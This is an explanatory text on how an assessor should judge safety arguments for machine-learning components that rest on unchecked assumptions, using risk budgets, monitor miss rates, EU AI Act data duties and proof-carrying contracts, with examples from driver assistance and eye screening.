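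## Judging an argument whose assumptions remain unchecked

Google and Tesla both relied on an assumption about image quality that nobody could confirm in advance for every image. Both responded with a monitor and a fallback, but developers have other options. They can make the component tolerate the failure, narrow the operating conditions, add independent evidence, make someone else responsible for keeping the assumption true, or decline to deploy. An assessor, who decides whether a safety case is good enough, must judge the developers' choice and the remaining risk.

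### What developers can do

The best outcome is usually a component that still works when an assumption fails. For example, a classifier that works at dusk does not need to assume daylight. Developers can retrain it on darker images or leave a safety margin, as the gearbox controller does for sensor error. But a margin works only if the error has a known limit, and retraining replaces the assumption about light with the assumption that the new images resemble the dusk conditions drivers will meet.

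It is easier to narrow the operating conditions, for example by excluding fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector that Herd and colleagues tested missed most people. This would raise the overall detection rate by only 0.04 percentage points, because 22 of the 24,650 people in the images appeared in such fog. An assessor who looked only at the overall rate would therefore miss both the problem and the benefit of the restriction. Narrowing fails if nothing enforces the limit or if fog forms during a journey, and it excludes only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

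Independent evidence, such as a laser scanner or a specialist's reading of an eye photograph, can reveal errors that don't show up in the component's own data. Hawkins and colleagues allow developers to set a less demanding requirement for a learned component if other parts provide redundancy. But two teams might each accept more misses because they expect the other's sensor to catch them, and neither sensor will if both fail for the same reason.

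A monitor and a fallback allow the system to stay in use most of the time, but they help only with failures the monitor can detect. If the fallback is a person, Hawkins and colleagues also want the requirements to account for automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. A driver who has watched the car brake correctly for months may be slow to take over.

Developers can assign the duty of checking an assumption to someone with better access. A garage, for example, can check a brake more easily than a software team can. But if that party lacks the information or equipment to check the assumption, assigning the duty does not make it more likely to hold.

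Declining to deploy is right when the possible harm is severe and none of the other options works. The drawback is that people continue to use whatever the system would have replaced, which in Thailand meant waiting weeks for a specialist's reading. Hawkins and colleagues accordingly list the performance of an existing system as one possible source of a criterion for acceptable risk.

A middle course is shadow mode, which Herd and colleagues describe, where the component processes real data but its outputs don't affect the vehicle. Engineers can collect evidence without exposing anyone to the component's mistakes. However, they still need someone to supply the ground truth, and they can't observe how drivers would behave once they relied on the system.

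### The risk budget

To compare these options, engineers can divide the risk among its sources. For an assumption A that fails from time to time,

hazard rate ≤ f + v × m + v × (1 − m) × b

Here f is the component's failure rate when A holds, v is the rate at which A fails, m is the share of those violations that the monitor misses, and b is the share of detected violations in which the fallback fails. The formula assumes the worst case, that every missed violation and every failed fallback creates a hazard.

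Suppose the component fails once in a million hours when A holds, and A does not hold in 1 of every 1,000 hours, counting each affected hour as one violation. The monitor misses 5% of violations, and the fallback fails 1% of the time.

| Source of hazard | Rate per million hours |
|---|---|
| Component fails although A holds | 1 |
| Monitor misses a violation | 50 |
| Monitor detects a violation but the fallback fails | 9.5 |
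| Total | 60.5 |

The component contributes less than 2% of the total. If the developers made it ten times more reliable, the total would fall only to 59.6, so an assessor should be wary of a safety case with hundreds of pages on the component and one page on the monitor.

To cut missed violations to 1 per million hours, the monitor would have to detect 99.9% of violations. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent violations with no misses, by the rule for tests without failures. Collecting that many natural violations would take about 3 million hours. If fallback failures also had to be limited to 1 per million hours, the fallback could fail in only about 1 of 1,000 cases.

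Making violations rarer has the same effect. If narrower operating conditions reduced them to 1 in 50,000 hours, the original monitor would miss 1 per million hours. Showing that violations are this rare takes about 150,000 hours without a violation, far fewer than 3 million. But somebody would have to confirm, without relying on the monitor, that the assumption held throughout those hours.

The formula has no term for false alarms. The example monitor in the earlier section raised a false alarm in about 1% of hours, or roughly 10,000 per million hours. If the fallback is hard braking and it causes a collision once in 10,000 activations, false alarms add about one collision per million hours. Developers who make a monitor more sensitive should include these collisions in the budget.

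The formula also does not suit an assumption that is either true or false for the whole life of the system, as many assumptions about training data are. Suppose there is a 5% chance that faulty labels have raised the component's failure rate from 1 per million hours to 1,000. The average is about 51 per million hours, but no car will have that rate, because every car with this software has the same rate, either 1 or 1,000. An assessor who accepts the average is accepting a 5% chance that the whole fleet has the fault, and careful driving would not remove that chance.

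### When a missed violation does no harm

The worst case is usually too pessimistic. In most foggy hours nobody steps in front of the car, and if someone does, the classifier may still detect them or the driver may brake. Herd and colleagues point out that missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian matters more than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden. If h is the probability that a missed violation leads to harm, the second term becomes

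v × m × h

If the monitor misses 50 violations per million hours and only 2% of missed violations cause harm (h = 2%), the rate of harm falls to 1 per million hours without any improvement to the monitor.

This can be a fair argument, but it needs separate evidence for h, drawn from the violations that the monitor misses. Thick fog may blind the camera, the monitor and the driver at the same time. If 1% of all violations would lead to harm but 10% of the missed ones would, the rate is 5 per million hours, not the 0.5 calculated from the 1% figure.

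Waiting for the evidence takes as long as before. To show that h is below 2%, engineers need about 150 missed violations without harm, which take 3 million hours to occur at 50 per million hours. With observation alone, engineers need about 3 million hours without an event to show that any rate is below 1 per million hours, whether or not they split it into factors. Splitting saves time only when they can measure some factors separately, for example by testing the monitor in artificial fog and counting pedestrians in ordinary traffic recordings.

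A small enough h would also remove the need for a monitor. If h were 0.1%, all 1,000 violations per million hours could go undetected and the rate of harm would still be 1 per million hours. When a target is met this way, an assessor should treat h as another assumption, probably the most important one.

### What the law and standards require

Laws and standards also assign duties concerning data. The EU AI Act divides these duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while the deployer uses it.

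The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. Providers must have suitable practices for identifying gaps in the data and formulating assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu extends the quality standard to labels.

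The Commission's summary of the article leaves out the qualification "to the best extent possible" and says that the data must be free of errors. The summary has no legal force, and the binding text is more realistic. But the qualification doesn't specify an error rate, so a provider could comply with the article and still have too many wrong labels for a particular safety argument.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers a narrower duty. Under paragraph 4, they must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control the data. The paragraph does not mention accuracy. Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months,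 which gives people time to label a sample of past cases.

According to the definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu, input data include data that a system acquires directly, so camera images count. But a person who uses a system for private purposes is not a deployer, so the owner who drives home at dusk would have no duty under Article 26.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must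 comply by 2 August 2030.

Aircraft, cars and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery come under separate product laws. EU bodies that write aviation rules for AI safety components must take into account the section of the Act that contains Article 10. For machinery, the Commission must adopt requirements that reflect the same section and four other articles, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The deployer's duty on input data does not carry over automatically, because it is in Article 26, which is in a different section and is not one of the four.

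In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing the detailed rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency opened a first proposal for three months of consultation and planned a second for 2026. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA says the evidence it wants includes controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on the data's quality and representativeness. It also wants evidence that the system works safely within its declared operating conditions, and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. That link matters when an assumption is unchecked, because someone must then trace how bad data would affect the aircraft.

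For road vehicles, the international specification ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the assurance argument, the data sets and measures during operation.

### Whether the responsible party can check

A duty reduces risk only if whoever holds it can detect a failure. Detecting a data quality failure usually requires access to the operating data, the model and the ground truth. The table applies this test to the two systems from the previous section.

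| Party | Operating data | Model | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the eye-screening system | Only if clinics share images | Yes | Only if specialists' findings come back |
| Clinic | Yes | Results and instructions only | Later, for patients whom a specialist assesses |
| Carmaker | Only what cars record and send | Yes | Only if someone labels the recordings |
| Driver | The road, but not what the software receives | No | Usually, when paying attention |

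Neither the clinic nor the developer has all the information needed to check whether the images are representative. A clinic has to compare its patients with those in the training data, but the developer holds those records. The developer may not know that a clinic has changed its camera. The clinic will therefore find it hard to meet a duty to supply "representative" images unless the developer states which cameras, light levels and patient groups its tests covered. With that list, the clinic could check its own equipment and patients, and the developer could ask for a sample of specialists' findings in return.

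Engineers can write this exchange into the interface between two parts of a system. Schuler, in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, proposes a "seam contract" for the point where rule-based software starts to use a learned component's output. The contract lists the assumptions, the responsible parties and the response to a violation. It separates properties that a monitor can check directly, such as a timestamp, from those that need statistical or offline evidence, such as whether a confidence score is well calibrated. A new model can keep the same data format but make different errors, so it would still need a new safety test even if it passed the format check. The proposal is a dissertation plan, and Schuler has not yet built or tested the tool.

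### Listing and assigning what remains

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a more developed scheme, in which AI agents that make payments and bookings must supply a mathematical proof with each action. For example, an agent booking a hotel might have to prove that the booking keeps total spending within 2,000 euros. A separate program checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct, so the guarantee holds even if someone has tampered with the agent.

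The proof concerns the system's records, and the records may not match the world. If w is the state of the world and s is the recorded state, safety needs two further conditions:

- **Fidelity:** s remains a valid description of w while the system runs.
- **Adequacy:** if s is a valid description of w and s satisfies the contract, then w is safe.

If a payment service charges a fee that the record omits, fidelity fails and the family may spend more than 2,000 euros even though every proof is correct. Similarly, the classifier's pixels may not accurately represent the street.

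Ciliberto and colleagues sort the supporting conditions by how the parties deal with them. The parties can prove a condition from stated premises, assign responsibility for it, mitigate the risk that it fails, or accept that risk. One condition may need several of these. For every premise that remains, they suggest recording who answers for it, what evidence exists and what happens if it fails. An invented record for the braking car might look like this:

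| Assumption | Treatment | Who answers for it | Evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² on a dry road | Assigned responsibility | Brake supplier, then garages | Track tests and service records | Limit the car's speed |
| The light sensor detects dusk | Mitigation | Vehicle engineers | Comparison with a reference meter | Hand over to the driver |
| Pedestrians resemble those in the training images | Accepted risk, with sampling | A named safety director | Randomly chosen drives, labelled every month | Suspend the function where errors rise |

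The evidence column helps prevent the main misuse of such a list, which is to accept an agreement to take responsibility for a failure in place of evidence that the service will respect its limits. Ciliberto and colleagues stress that one does not replace the other. A supplier's promise to pay compensation helps settle who bears the loss, but it doesn't make a pedestrian easier to detect.

The wording of each entry also affects whether it stays true. If the log is accurate, "the sensor read 1,200 lux at 17:04" is still true after dark, when "there is enough light" may not be. The historical wording is easier to defend, but the developers then have to show that a reading of that age is enough for safe braking, which is a question of adequacy.

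When a fact has no agreed test, the parties to a contract can appoint an expert, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. This is a sensible way to decide whether a hotel suits a family, but not whether the road is clear, because someone could be standing there whatever verdict the carmaker and its supplier have agreed to accept.

Accepting a risk is similarly limited because, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, a contract may suit its parties while harming others. The carmaker and the driver can agree to accept the risk in fog, but the pedestrian has not agreed to it. Ciliberto and colleagues also conclude that if the available observations cannot reveal a failure, the parties need more evidence or must explicitly accept the risk. This applies to the e-scooter example, since no unlabelled image could reveal that the right answer had changed.

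The scheme is better suited to software tools that keep reliable records than to cameras. Ciliberto and colleagues have not evaluated these arrangements in practice. A team could use the list for a classifier now, without their mathematics.

### Whether a conditional argument is worth having

There is a good case against arguments that rest on unchecked assumptions. People remember "the system is safe" and forget the conditions. Developers also tend to work on what they can prove, which in the risk budget above was less than 2% of the hazard rate. And a precise result can make a weak conclusion look strong, since all that the argument supports is

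P(safe) ≥ P(safe if the assumptions hold) × P(the assumptions hold)

Suppose a proof gives a 99.9% probability of safety if its assumptions hold, and an assessor is 80% confident that they do. The argument then supports only about an 80% probability of safety. Improving the proof's figure to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, while raising confidence in the assumptions to 90% adds ten points. Confidence is harder to sustain when there are many assumptions. If there are ten, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 60% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not.

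Assumptions remain even when a document leaves them out. A team that reports only a successful road test is still assuming that future roads will resemble the test route, but a reviewer is less likely to notice. A written argument also makes it easier to see what to review after a change. If a supplier replaces a sensor, engineers can follow the argument from that sensor to each conclusion that depends on it.

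Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2017 study that traced failures in formally verified software systems to their specifications and to their interactions with unverified parts. A proof cannot protect a system from a false assumption, but engineers who know what the proof does not cover know where to look for the remaining faults.

A conditional argument is therefore useful for deciding what to check, restrict or monitor next, but it is poor evidence that a system is safe now. An assessor can approve the reasoning and still refuse the deployment, and should refuse it when a false assumption could cause severe harm, nobody has checked that assumption, and nobody has a credible plan for its failure.

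### Questions for an assessor

1. For each unchecked assumption, which requirement fails if it is false, and how would anyone find out?
2. Did the developers add any assumption after a failed test? If so, what keeps the system from operating where that assumption is false?
3. What is the largest entry in the risk budget, and is that where the developers spent their effort?
4. How many independent violations did they use to measure the monitor's miss rate, and how closely did any artificial ones resemble real ones?
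5. Does the argument rely on missed violations being harmless? Does the evidence come from violations that the monitor missed?
6. Could the same event disable the component, the monitor and the fallback?
7. Which assumptions, if false, would be false for every copy of the system at once?
8. Has each party with a duty agreed to it, and does that party have the data, the knowledge of the model and the ground truth that it needs?
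9. Who labels a random sample of operating data, how often, and how large a rise in errors could that sample detect?
10. Who accepted the remaining risk, and did anyone speak for the people exposed to it?
11. What result would lead the developers to restrict or withdraw the system, and who has the authority to order it?
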